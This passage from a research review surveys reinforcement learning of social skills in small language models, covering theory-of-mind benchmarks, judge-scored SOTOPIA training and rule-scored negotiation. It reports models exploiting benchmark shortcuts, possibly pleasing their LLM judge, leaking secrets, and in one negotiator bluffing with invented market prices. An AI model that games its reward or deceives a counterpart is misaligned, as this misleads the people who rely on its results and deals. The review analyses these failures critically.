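*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for the right format and 1 for the right answer. Suppose all eight attempts at the question about Isabella have the right format, but only two give the right answer, "blue crate". Those two earn 2 points each and the other six earn 1, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The format point doesn't affect these advantages because every attempt earned it.

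GRPO also limits how far one group of attempts can change the model. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt *i* under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The fourth step maximises the group's average of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ )

where "clip" replaces any ρᵢ outside the two limits with the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2, a right attempt in the example can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so there is nothing to gain from making it more than 20% likelier in one update. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Zhong and colleagues left this out for text-only models.

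An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. But if all eight attempts are wrong in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen ways of answering that the model already uses some of the time, and these may include shortcuts.

### Large gains that did not transfer

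Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 900 questions from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Stories | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Template stories about moved objects | First- to third-order beliefs, and some facts |
| FANToM | Conversations that characters join and leave | Two-way questions about false beliefs, with some about true beliefs and facts |
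| ExploreToM | Events that a search algorithm chose because they confuse language models, retold as prose | 70% that need theory of mind, 30% that need only simpler tracking |

The researchers trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets. A response received a reward of 0.1 for the correct format, plus 1 if it was correctly formatted and its answer was right. They used REINFORCE++, an algorithm closely related to GRPO that compares each reward with those in the whole training batch.

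They kept a fourth dataset, OpenToM, for testing. A language model wrote its stories, in which one character moves an object and another may or may not notice. The questions ask where a character thinks the object is, or require a further step, such as whether the character thinks a container has become fuller. A second test reused FANToM's conversations but asked for a list of all the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

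| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but told to reason | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on but hardly at all on the others. Across the seven combinations, accuracy on OpenToM ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. With about 600 test questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

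The FANToM results show that the learning was narrow. The untrained model scored 27% on two-way questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was biased towards the wrong answer. A model can correct such a bias by changing its usual answer, without getting better at working out who knows what. That would also explain why the trained model scored 91.5% on these questions but did not improve on the list questions, which depend on the same conversations.

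The version published in July 2026 has a less categorical title, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* Sarangi and Salam (2026) report in it that accuracy on unseen benchmarks did sometimes rise, but the gains came at unpredictable points in training and did not carry over to other unseen benchmarks. They still conclude that the models probably overfitted to their training data.

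### Why fourth-order questions became the easiest

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on particular orders of Hi-ToM questions:

| Trained on | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but told to reason | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

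The untrained model generally did worse as the nesting deepened. Training on the first three orders reversed this, and the model did best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. A model that reasoned through each belief in turn should have done worst on them. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the trained model had exploited regularities in the template.

Zhong and colleagues saw the same reversal in their own training and then found a regularity that could cause it. They report that always giving the object's location at the moment the outermost character leaves is correct for 99% of third- and fourth-order questions and 95% of all questions.

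If the outermost character is the first one in the question, this wording can't be exact. Isabella comes first in the question about her and Aiden, and the pear was in the red chest when she left, but the right answer is the blue crate. The template does support a very similar rule, in which the model finds the character in the question who left first and gives the object's location at that moment. That character saw nothing afterwards and has no reason to think the others' beliefs changed, while everyone who stayed knows what that character last saw. The order of the names makes no difference, so the model can ignore the nesting.

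This rule also explains why more nesting could make the questions easier. A first-order question has a one in five chance of being about the first character to leave, while a fourth-order question includes that character four times in five. Suppose a model ignored the question altogether and always gave the object's location when the first character left. If each character moves the object half the time, its expected accuracy in a one-round story without misleading claims is close to that of the model trained only on fourth-order questions:

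| | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the location at the first departure | 39 | 61 | 78 | 90 |
| Model trained on fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

The model may have used some other rule, and longer stories complicate the calculation. But even a rule this crude would do well on the questions meant to be hardest and fail on most of the simplest ones.

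The first-departure rule is valid within the template but fails when a character can learn something after leaving, as in ExploreToM, where some characters secretly watch an object being moved.

### Accuracy without written reasoning

If a rule like this is enough, a model should not need to write out its reasoning. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, tested this by training Qwen models of several sizes on 2,000 Hi-ToM questions, none of them fourth-order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. One version of each model learned through GRPO, with a reward for format and correct answers. Another learned by supervised training on the answers alone. Their accuracies on new fourth-order questions were:

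| Parameters | Untrained | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |

Supervised training without any written reasoning did at least as well as GRPO at three of the four model sizes. GRPO led to what the researchers call "reasoning collapse" in the models with up to 3 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. The smallest models often just repeated the answer in the space for reasoning.

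The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing at length, and their reasoning was useful. Lu and colleagues took the reasoning of one of them, a variant built for long texts, removed the conclusion and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model raised it to only 55.8%.

These results show that the benchmarks don't require written reasoning. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a network could in principle track beliefs internally without writing anything down. But a model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have learned fourth-order reasoning from 3,200 examples when the template has such a simple rule.

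### An audit of eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues then searched eight datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model sample questions with their answers and asked it to suggest rules that might give the answers without reasoning about minds. They wrote each rule as a simple program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A dataset failed if any rule beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points.

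A second check measured how well surface features predicted which option was right. Examples are an option's length and how many words it shares with the story. For a feature Z and the correctness of an option Y, the score is

I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and I(Z; Y), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty disappears once Z is known. The score is 0 if the feature is useless and 1 if it gives the answer away. A dataset failed if the average over all features was 0.15 or more.

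Four datasets failed: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi, an older set of template stories. Sarangi and Salam had trained on the first three. Some of the rules that Zhong and colleagues found were:

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a room, give the only or most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If it asks for a container, give the last one in the story | 72% |
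| FANToM | If it asks whether somebody knows something, say yes if their name appears in the shortened conversation | 85% |
| FANToM | If one of two options is that the text "does not provide" the information, choose the other | 100% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", give the last container | 100% |

One ExploreToM rule applies to 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of them, and the second applies to the other 42% and is right on 72%, so together they answer 87% of all the questions correctly.

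Some of these rules answer questions that don't require theory of mind. "Where is the apple really?" is a question about a fact, and the last container is the correct answer. The FANToM rules cover factual questions and questions about what somebody knows, whereas Sarangi and Salam trained mostly on questions about false beliefs. The audit is therefore most convincing for Hi-ToM, where the rule replaces the nested reasoning that the questions were meant to test. For FANToM, it shows that parts of the dataset are easy to exploit, but not that Sarangi and Salam's model exploited them.

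### Training on the datasets that passed

OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed the audit. ToMATO has conversations and asks about the speakers' beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge. MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with video. On these, Zhong and colleagues compared supervised training on answers alone with two kinds of RL. In one, the model reasoned in writing before it answered. In the other, it answered immediately. The accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over three runs, were:

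| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO | MMToM | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 87.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| RL without reasoning | 78.7 | 87.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| RL with reasoning | 89.1 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 81.1 |

RL with reasoning did best on all four. On OpenToM, its advantage over supervised training came mainly from second-order questions and questions about attitudes. Both reached 95.0% on first-order questions, but RL with reasoning scored 87.7% on second-order ones and supervised training 77.3%. The attitude questions ask, for example, how Matthew, who loves bananas, feels when Grant moves one out of his reach. RL without reasoning left accuracy on these questions at the untrained model's 36%, while supervised training raised it to 65% and RL with reasoning to 76%.

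The written reasoning seems to have contributed to the answers. When the researchers gave the untrained model this reasoning without the final answer, its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. In a further experiment, they added a reward for correctly labelling whose belief the question asked about and whom or what the belief concerned, a common source of mistakes. The trained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose slightly, to 90.6%.

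The comparison does not show that RL is better than supervised training in general, because the supervised models were trained only on answers. Supervised training on well-written reasoning might have done better. Zhong and colleagues used only answers so that neither method would need anyone to write out the reasoning.

To test whether the models relied on the facts that determine the answer, the researchers had GPT-5 change a few words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too. On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after RL with reasoning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised training. They also calculated a minimum for how often a model that was right about the original story was right about the changed one as well:

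(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) / accuracy before

For RL with reasoning, this is (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 = 0.79, and for supervised training it is 0.59. A model that had only memorised which answer goes with which kind of story would score much lower. But the supervised model's large drop suggests that OpenToM also contains cues that the audit missed, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

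### How far the skill transfers

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Sarangi and Salam saw no improvement on OpenToM after training on datasets with shortcuts, while Zhong and colleagues saw a large improvement after training on OpenToM itself. Both studies also found that training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM. The accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.6% to about 35%, whether they used supervised training or either kind of RL. Sarangi and Salam's model fell from 44.4% to 37.1% with a different RL algorithm. The training data therefore explains these drops better than the algorithm does.

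It is less certain that better data produces a general skill, because Zhong and colleagues mostly tested models on material close to the training data. A model trained only on first-order OpenToM questions scored 74.3% on second-order ones with RL and 65.3% with supervised training. When the researchers moved MMToM's stories from an apartment to settings such as outer space or a medieval castle, accuracy fell by 2.4 points after RL and by about 7 after supervised training. Both results are useful evidence of flexibility, but neither test used a different kind of question.

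Their test across datasets was the closest to Sarangi and Salam's. After RL with reasoning on OpenToM, the model scored 70.4% on ToMATO, up from 67.5% before training, and 71.0% on ExploreToM, up from 62.0%. ExploreToM had failed their own audit, so the larger gain may not reflect better reasoning about beliefs. The 2.9-point gain on ToMATO is about the same size as Sarangi and Salam's best gain on OpenToM, 2.6 points, which they did not consider significant. Telling their untrained model to reason had raised its accuracy on OpenToM by 3.9 points. RL did much less damage than supervised training, which lowered accuracy on ToMATO to 56.8%, but this does not show that RL taught the model a general skill.

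Another study of RL on belief questions, this time about first-person videos, also suggests that gains transfer poorly. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with their own version, which contrasts what happened with what might have happened. Their figures imply that ordinary GRPO gained more than 20 points on familiar material but less than one on unfamiliar material. Even good transfer between question sets would not show how a model acts on what it infers. *Position* (2024) makes this objection to most theory-of-mind benchmarks, and Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, found that better scores do not always improve a model's interactions with people.

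Model size can't explain the difference between the two main studies, since both used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it does affect what smaller models learn. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On the simplest location questions in OpenToM, accuracy after training was 61.1% for the smallest model and 91.6% for the largest. On ToMi, which failed the audit, the smallest model reached 71.2% and the largest 75.3%, and none scored below 67.9%, as one would expect if small models can also learn its shortcuts. Hi-ToM does not fit this pattern, because the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 46.1% on it. The studies by Lu and colleagues and by Sarangi and Salam reached about 83%, and both trained for longer or on more questions, so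 even a simple rule may take a lot of training to find.

Oh and colleagues also had models replace free reasoning with a short if-then rule, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". Average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.2%. The reward checked only that the rule contained "if" followed by some text. When the researchers gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, those from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer made it less accurate, while most of those from larger models made it more accurate.

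For much larger models, the evidence is indirect. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gave psychological tests to commercial models that had learned to reason through verifiable rewards. These models handled reworded and altered questions better than other models did. The researchers attribute this to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds. Their explanation fits how GRPO works, since it strengthens answers that a model can already produce. But commercial models differ in many other ways, and Claude was the only one the researchers could test with its reasoning switched on and off. None of these studies trained a large model on one kind of belief question and then tested it on another, so the failure to transfer may be a limit of small models, of the datasets or of the reward.

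## Rewarding language models with scores from a judge

A program can check an answer about where Isabella thinks the pear is, but most conversations have no right answer and no winner. If one camper asks another to share the only blanket, no formula can measure how well the request went. Researchers therefore have another language model, the judge, score the conversation, and they train the policy on those scores. Like the belief questions, this rewards social behaviour directly, but it adds the risk that the policy learns to get high scores from the judge without getting better at dealing with people.

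### SOTOPIA and its seven scores

Most of this work uses SOTOPIA, an environment in which two players take on characters with private goals. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write 90 scenarios and 40 characters. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90, but neither knows the other's goal. Each character also has a personality, an occupation and a secret. Friends can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. An interaction lasts at most 20 turns, and on each turn a player can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave.

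The judge then scores each player on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters on a sample of 200 conversations. The last column gives the correlation for characters played by language models, where 1 would be perfect:

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Correlation with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal | 0.71 |
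| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains or losses | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Norms or laws broken | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Secrets revealed | 0.22 |

The overall score is the average of the seven scores, so it can't exceed 40/7, or about 5.7. GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human raters on goals but a poor one on secrets, and when it disagreed with them, it usually gave higher scores. SOTOPIA began as a test, but *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train models.

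### A reward for each utterance

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which utterances earned it. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, divided it up in five steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and each finished conversation gets a score G for goal completion.
2. GPT-4o rereads the conversation and rates how much each utterance contributed, as a fraction A between 0 and 1. The utterance's reward is G × A.
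3. The same procedure gives each utterance a reward for relationship and one for knowledge. The three rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged.
4. A reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, learns to predict this average from the utterance and the conversation before it.
5. The policy, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It then trains with GRPO, writing 16 versions of an utterance for the reward model to score.

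An utterance with a contribution of two-thirds gets a reward of 6 if the conversation scored 9, but 2 if it scored 3. To preserve this difference, the rescaling has to use the lowest and highest rewards from many conversations, because the conversation's score, G, would cancel out if both came from the same conversation.

The reward model is necessary in the last step because the rest of the conversation doesn't exist yet. GPT-4o's ratings could reflect whether an early concession helped later, but the reward model has to predict this. When GPT-4o also rated utterances without access to what followed, the trained policy's goal score was 6.69, compared with 7.81 for the full method.

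These scores come from SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios, with a model trained only by imitation as the partner. Yu and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the score:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full goal score | 5.61 |
| Only the most important utterance gets it | 6.64 |
| Utterances get shares that add up to it | 6.74 |
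| Each utterance is rated independently | 7.21 |
| The same, with relationship and knowledge added | 7.81 |

Three of the four ways of dividing the goal score did no better than imitation, so the RL stage helped only when credit was assigned well. Rewarding the relationship alone gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding the goal alone. Adding believability to the reward lowered the score to 6.30. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41, although Yu and colleagues describe the weights as having little impact.

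With GPT-4o as the partner, the small trained model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97. Yu and colleagues argue that a model that only copied GPT-4o could not have beaten it. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and only the small model had trained on its ratings, so the result could equally mean that the small model had learned to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly.

### Training on whole conversations

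Sotopia-RL improves one utterance at a time. Two methods from 2026 train on complete conversations instead. One is called SocialRL, a name that two research groups chose independently for different methods. In this version, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, have a reward model write two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six dimensions after every turn. The dimensions include progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the other person, and the score for each is the share of criteria met. Rapport counts for more early on, the goal in the middle, and a balanced ending late. The reward for a turn is

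0.3 × (weighted average of the six scores) + (score for the outcome, on the last turn only)

The researchers used PPO instead of GRPO. By the fifth turn, one negotiation may be close to agreement and another close to collapse. PPO can estimate a different expected reward for each, while GRPO compares both with the same group average. With identical rewards, the model trained with PPO scored 9.9 percentage points higher on goal achievement against GPT-5.5 than the one trained with GRPO.

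Wang and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models' goal achievement rose by an average of 10.7 points on scenarios from SOTOPIA-π and 9.6 points on AgentSense, a separate benchmark based on film and television scripts. On AgentSense, Gemma-3-4B rose from 46.3% to 68.1%, while LLaMA3.1-8B, which started at 86.0%, rose only to 87.2%.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the other method, OMAR. A single Qwen-2.5-7B model plays every participant in a conversation, and at the end GPT-5 scores each participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. Training spreads this reward first over the turns and then over the tokens within each turn, because spreading it directly over thousands of tokens made training unstable.

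In 100 conversations with the original model, the trained model scored higher on SOTOPIA's main dimensions. Its lead was larger on five finer skills that the reward did not include, among them empathy and seeking compromise. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises a friend who is trying to eat healthily that they will go to a salad bar together tomorrow.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that collaboration can emerge from competing goals. This seems to contradict Piche and colleagues, whose models became greedy when trained by self-play on their own scores. But OMAR's reward includes points for improving the relationship and following social rules, so it partly rewards compromise directly. The conversation also ends before the promised visit to the salad bar, so the promise earns the same reward whether or not the character would keep it.

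### Pleasing the judge

Yu and colleagues had people score 28 conversations for each training method, without knowing which method had produced them. These ratings are the most direct evidence on whether a policy has learned to please its judge:

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

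The goal-only version scored higher than SOTOPIA-π by about the same amount in GPT-4o's ratings (0.37 points) and in human ratings (0.39). Adding the other two dimensions raised GPT-4o's ratings by another 0.60 points, but human ratings by only 0.09. The human figure is uncertain because there were so few conversations, but most of the extra gain seems to have been specific to GPT-4o's ratings.

Yu and colleagues say their results show no reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. One reason they give is that four other language models, used as judges, also scored the three-dimension version higher, by 0.56 to 0.90 points. However, people saw little of this improvement, so the models may share GPT-4o's biases. A second judge can reveal that a policy has exploited a flaw in the first only if it doesn't have the same flaw.

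A high correlation with human scores can also be misleading, because a judge that gave every conversation two points too many would still correlate perfectly with people. In Yu and colleagues' study, the correlation rose from 0.754 for the goal-only version to 0.866 for the three-dimension version, while the gap between the judge's and people's average scores widened from 1.41 to 1.92 points. Wang and colleagues checked their judge on 100 conversations and found correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. These correlations are good evidence that the judge ranks conversations much as people do, but not that people would see the same gains from training.

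Other changes in Sotopia-RL's behaviour are worrying. Its average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation alone to 77, and its conversations grew from 14.4 turns to 19.6. People in Zhou and colleagues' study used about 17 words per turn, though Yu and colleagues see the model's longer exchanges as richer interaction. The reward did not cover keeping secrets, and the trained model gave away more of them. Its average score for secrets over all 90 scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61. Its gain in goal score over imitation was 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

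An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a judge's criteria can distort what a policy learns. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster, without spoiling the mood. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin himself suggests a one-minute limit, and the judge gives Ethan 0 for his goal. The trained Ethan proposes a timer, accepts Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds, and gets 1. Giving Ethan no credit for Benjamin's idea is reasonable if the score is meant to measure skill, but a policy trained on such scores learns to take the lead visibly, even when agreeing would make the game faster.

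OMAR's gains are hard to interpret for the same reason, since GPT-5 models provided both the training rewards and the test scores. Jiang and colleagues also saw a cruder failure, in which models repeated their instructions or mixed languages and still earned reward when the conversation ended well. This also happened when they trained models on a game in which the reward came from winning or losing, so it doesn't depend on a judge scoring the outcome. To limit this, the team began with supervised training on good conversations, stopped training when the problem became severe, and had GPT-5 check every utterance, cancelling the reward for any that failed.

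### Negotiation without a judge

One way to avoid pleasing the judge is to choose conversations whose results a rule can score. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, did this in the other method called SocialRL. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to negotiate on behalf of a user in six domains. In price negotiations, the buyer's reward is

(highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

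limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the domain based on Craigslist advertisements, the highest price is the seller's listing and the lowest is the buyer's private target. For one item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the untrained model opened at $209 and ended up paying $275, which earned 0. The trained model offered $150, then $165, rejected $250 and paid $190, which earned 1.

Training a separate model for each domain raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619, about level with GPT-5.2 at 0.613 but below GPT-5.5 at 0.708. Hua and colleagues then tested every model in all six domains:

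| Trained on | Craigslist (price) | Marketplace (price) | Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing items) | CaSiNo (dividing supplies) | Job Interview (contract) | Calendar (meeting time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Craigslist | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Marketplace | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
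| CaSiNo | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Job Interview | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Calendar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Transfer was strongest between domains with a similar structure, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the two price negotiations. Training on either of the two games about dividing goods raised the score on the other by only about 0.015, and training on Job Interview helped both more. Some training lowered scores in other domains. For example, training on Calendar almost halved the score on Craigslist.

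Most of the largest transfer, from Craigslist to Marketplace, also came before RL. The Craigslist model first learned by imitation to open with low offers, because RL alone had failed to teach it this. After imitation it already scored 0.444 on Marketplace, and RL raised that only to 0.491. Hua and colleagues still used the transfer results to choose a training order for the six domains that would limit the harm. A single model trained in that order averaged 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order.

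They also tested whether reasoning explicitly about the other side helps. Prompting the untrained model to infer the other side's preferences and predict its next move lowered its average score in four domains from 0.454 to 0.353. Supervised training on GPT-5.2's examples of such reasoning raised the score to 0.546, while training on GPT-5.2's actions alone raised it to 0.500. Across the trained models, better predictions of the other side's next move were associated with better deals, but better inferences about its preferences were not.

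Flattery can't raise a score computed by a rule, but the rule misses whatever it doesn't measure. The Craigslist negotiator had no information about market prices, yet it learned to cite them and invented some of them. Hua and colleagues describe this bluffing as a limitation. Their reward counts only the agreed price, so a lie that lowers the price is rewarded more than an honest argument that doesn't.

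Defenders of judges can also reply that most social interactions don't end in something a rule can score, such as an agreed price. In one SOTOPIA scenario, a member of a support group has to advise a newcomer with social anxiety without overwhelming them. Yu and colleagues argue that such tasks need ratings on several dimensions because they have no verifiable answer. This is a good reason to use a judge, but it also means that no rule can catch the judge's mistakes, so human checks matter most in these cases. Where a rule does exist, a judge can have a more limited role, as in Jiang and colleagues' filter. In their win-or-loss game, the result sets the reward and GPT-5 can only take credit away, so a favourable judgement from GPT-5 can't earn a policy extra reward.

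## Testing whether an agent has learned a social skill

An agent that negotiates good prices may have understood the seller, or it may have learned that a low opening offer works on most sellers. The reward is the same either way. Asking the agent what the seller wants is not a sufficient test either, because an agent can answer such questions correctly and then not use the answers when it acts.

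### Prediction and action

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues turn this difference into two measurements. Literal theory of mind is how well an agent predicts a co-player, and its general measure is

error = D( φ(actual actions), φ(predicted actions) )

where φ picks out what to predict, such as a move or the goal behind it, and D measures how far off the prediction is. In their experiments, the researchers simply counted how many of the co-player's moves the agent predicted. Functional theory of mind is how well the agent adapts to the co-player, which they measure as regret:

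regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earned in round *t*, and r*ₜ is what the best possible response to that co-player would have earned.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a co-player that always plays rock. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly predicted 96.8% of the moves of co-players that always repeat one move. Acting on a wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which on average scores 1.5 points less than a win, so a player who always acted on these predictions would have had a regret of 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 per round. The model's actual regret was 0.971. Open models like this one chose the three moves about equally often. This is the game's Nash equilibrium and a sensible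 defence against an unknown opponent, but it fails to exploit one that never changes its move.

The newer Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.238 when the prompt included the co-player's next move, so part of its difficulty was choosing a reply. A simple program that kept a table of which moves had scored well had a regret of only 0.083. A model can also choose good replies despite predicting moves poorly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.074 against single-move co-players, although it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against co-players that responded to its moves in a tit-for-tat style.

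Riemer and colleagues accept that RL on these games would easily remove the gap. Regret differs from reward only by a constant, so RL trains functional theory of mind directly, at least with the co-players used in training. But low regret shows only that an agent adapted to a particular co-player, not how it did so, because the table-keeping program also achieved low regret without representing what its co-player wanted or believed.

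### Results on newer models

Those scores are now mostly of historical interest. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models against rock-paper-scissors opponents that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. They renamed the moves J, Q and Z so that models could not rely on familiar words. GPT-5, tested in 2025, earned more than human players against all three opponents. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and a DeepSeek chat model did much worse.

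A better score is not always evidence of better prediction, as their other game shows. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Prompting models to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised the payoff of all three models tested with and without the prompt. Yet DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which an adaptive employer can easily exploit. Its gain may have come just from varying its choices.

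*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a game that makes them act on beliefs. The player, a teammate and some opponents watch objects go in and out of containers, and people leave the room and return. The game then announces who must name the contents of one container, and a right answer earns that person's team a point. The player can tell somebody what is in a container, ask about it, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. When the teammate has to answer, the player should tell them the truth if their belief is false and pass if it is already true.

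When models had to respond without written reasoning, they correctly answered 99.7% of direct questions about a teammate's false belief. But they chose the right action only 64.3% of the time in the task that mixed true and false beliefs, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. Their accuracy rose to 97.4% when the prompt listed who believed what, which shows that they understood the rules. They usually erred by telling people things unnecessarily. The best models were nearly perfect when they could write out their reasoning.

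*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates such results to a wider "knowing-doing gap". In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) offer a way to understand this gap by separating the decision about whether a situation calls for theory of mind from the reasoning that follows. A model asked directly about a belief doesn't have to make that decision, but in Ackerman's game it must recognise without prompting that the teammate's belief matters.

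### Simpler means to the same score

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that even good actions may not come from theory of mind. They list tasks that researchers had used to study it, including the food game that some of their own team had built, and suggest a simpler way to succeed at each. In the three-landmark game, for example, agents could choose landmarks based on everyone's starting positions, without inferring anyone's intentions. In repeated social dilemmas they could play tit-for-tat, and in the card game Hanabi they could exploit statistical regularities. The paper presents these shortcuts as possibilities and does not claim to have found them in the trained networks.

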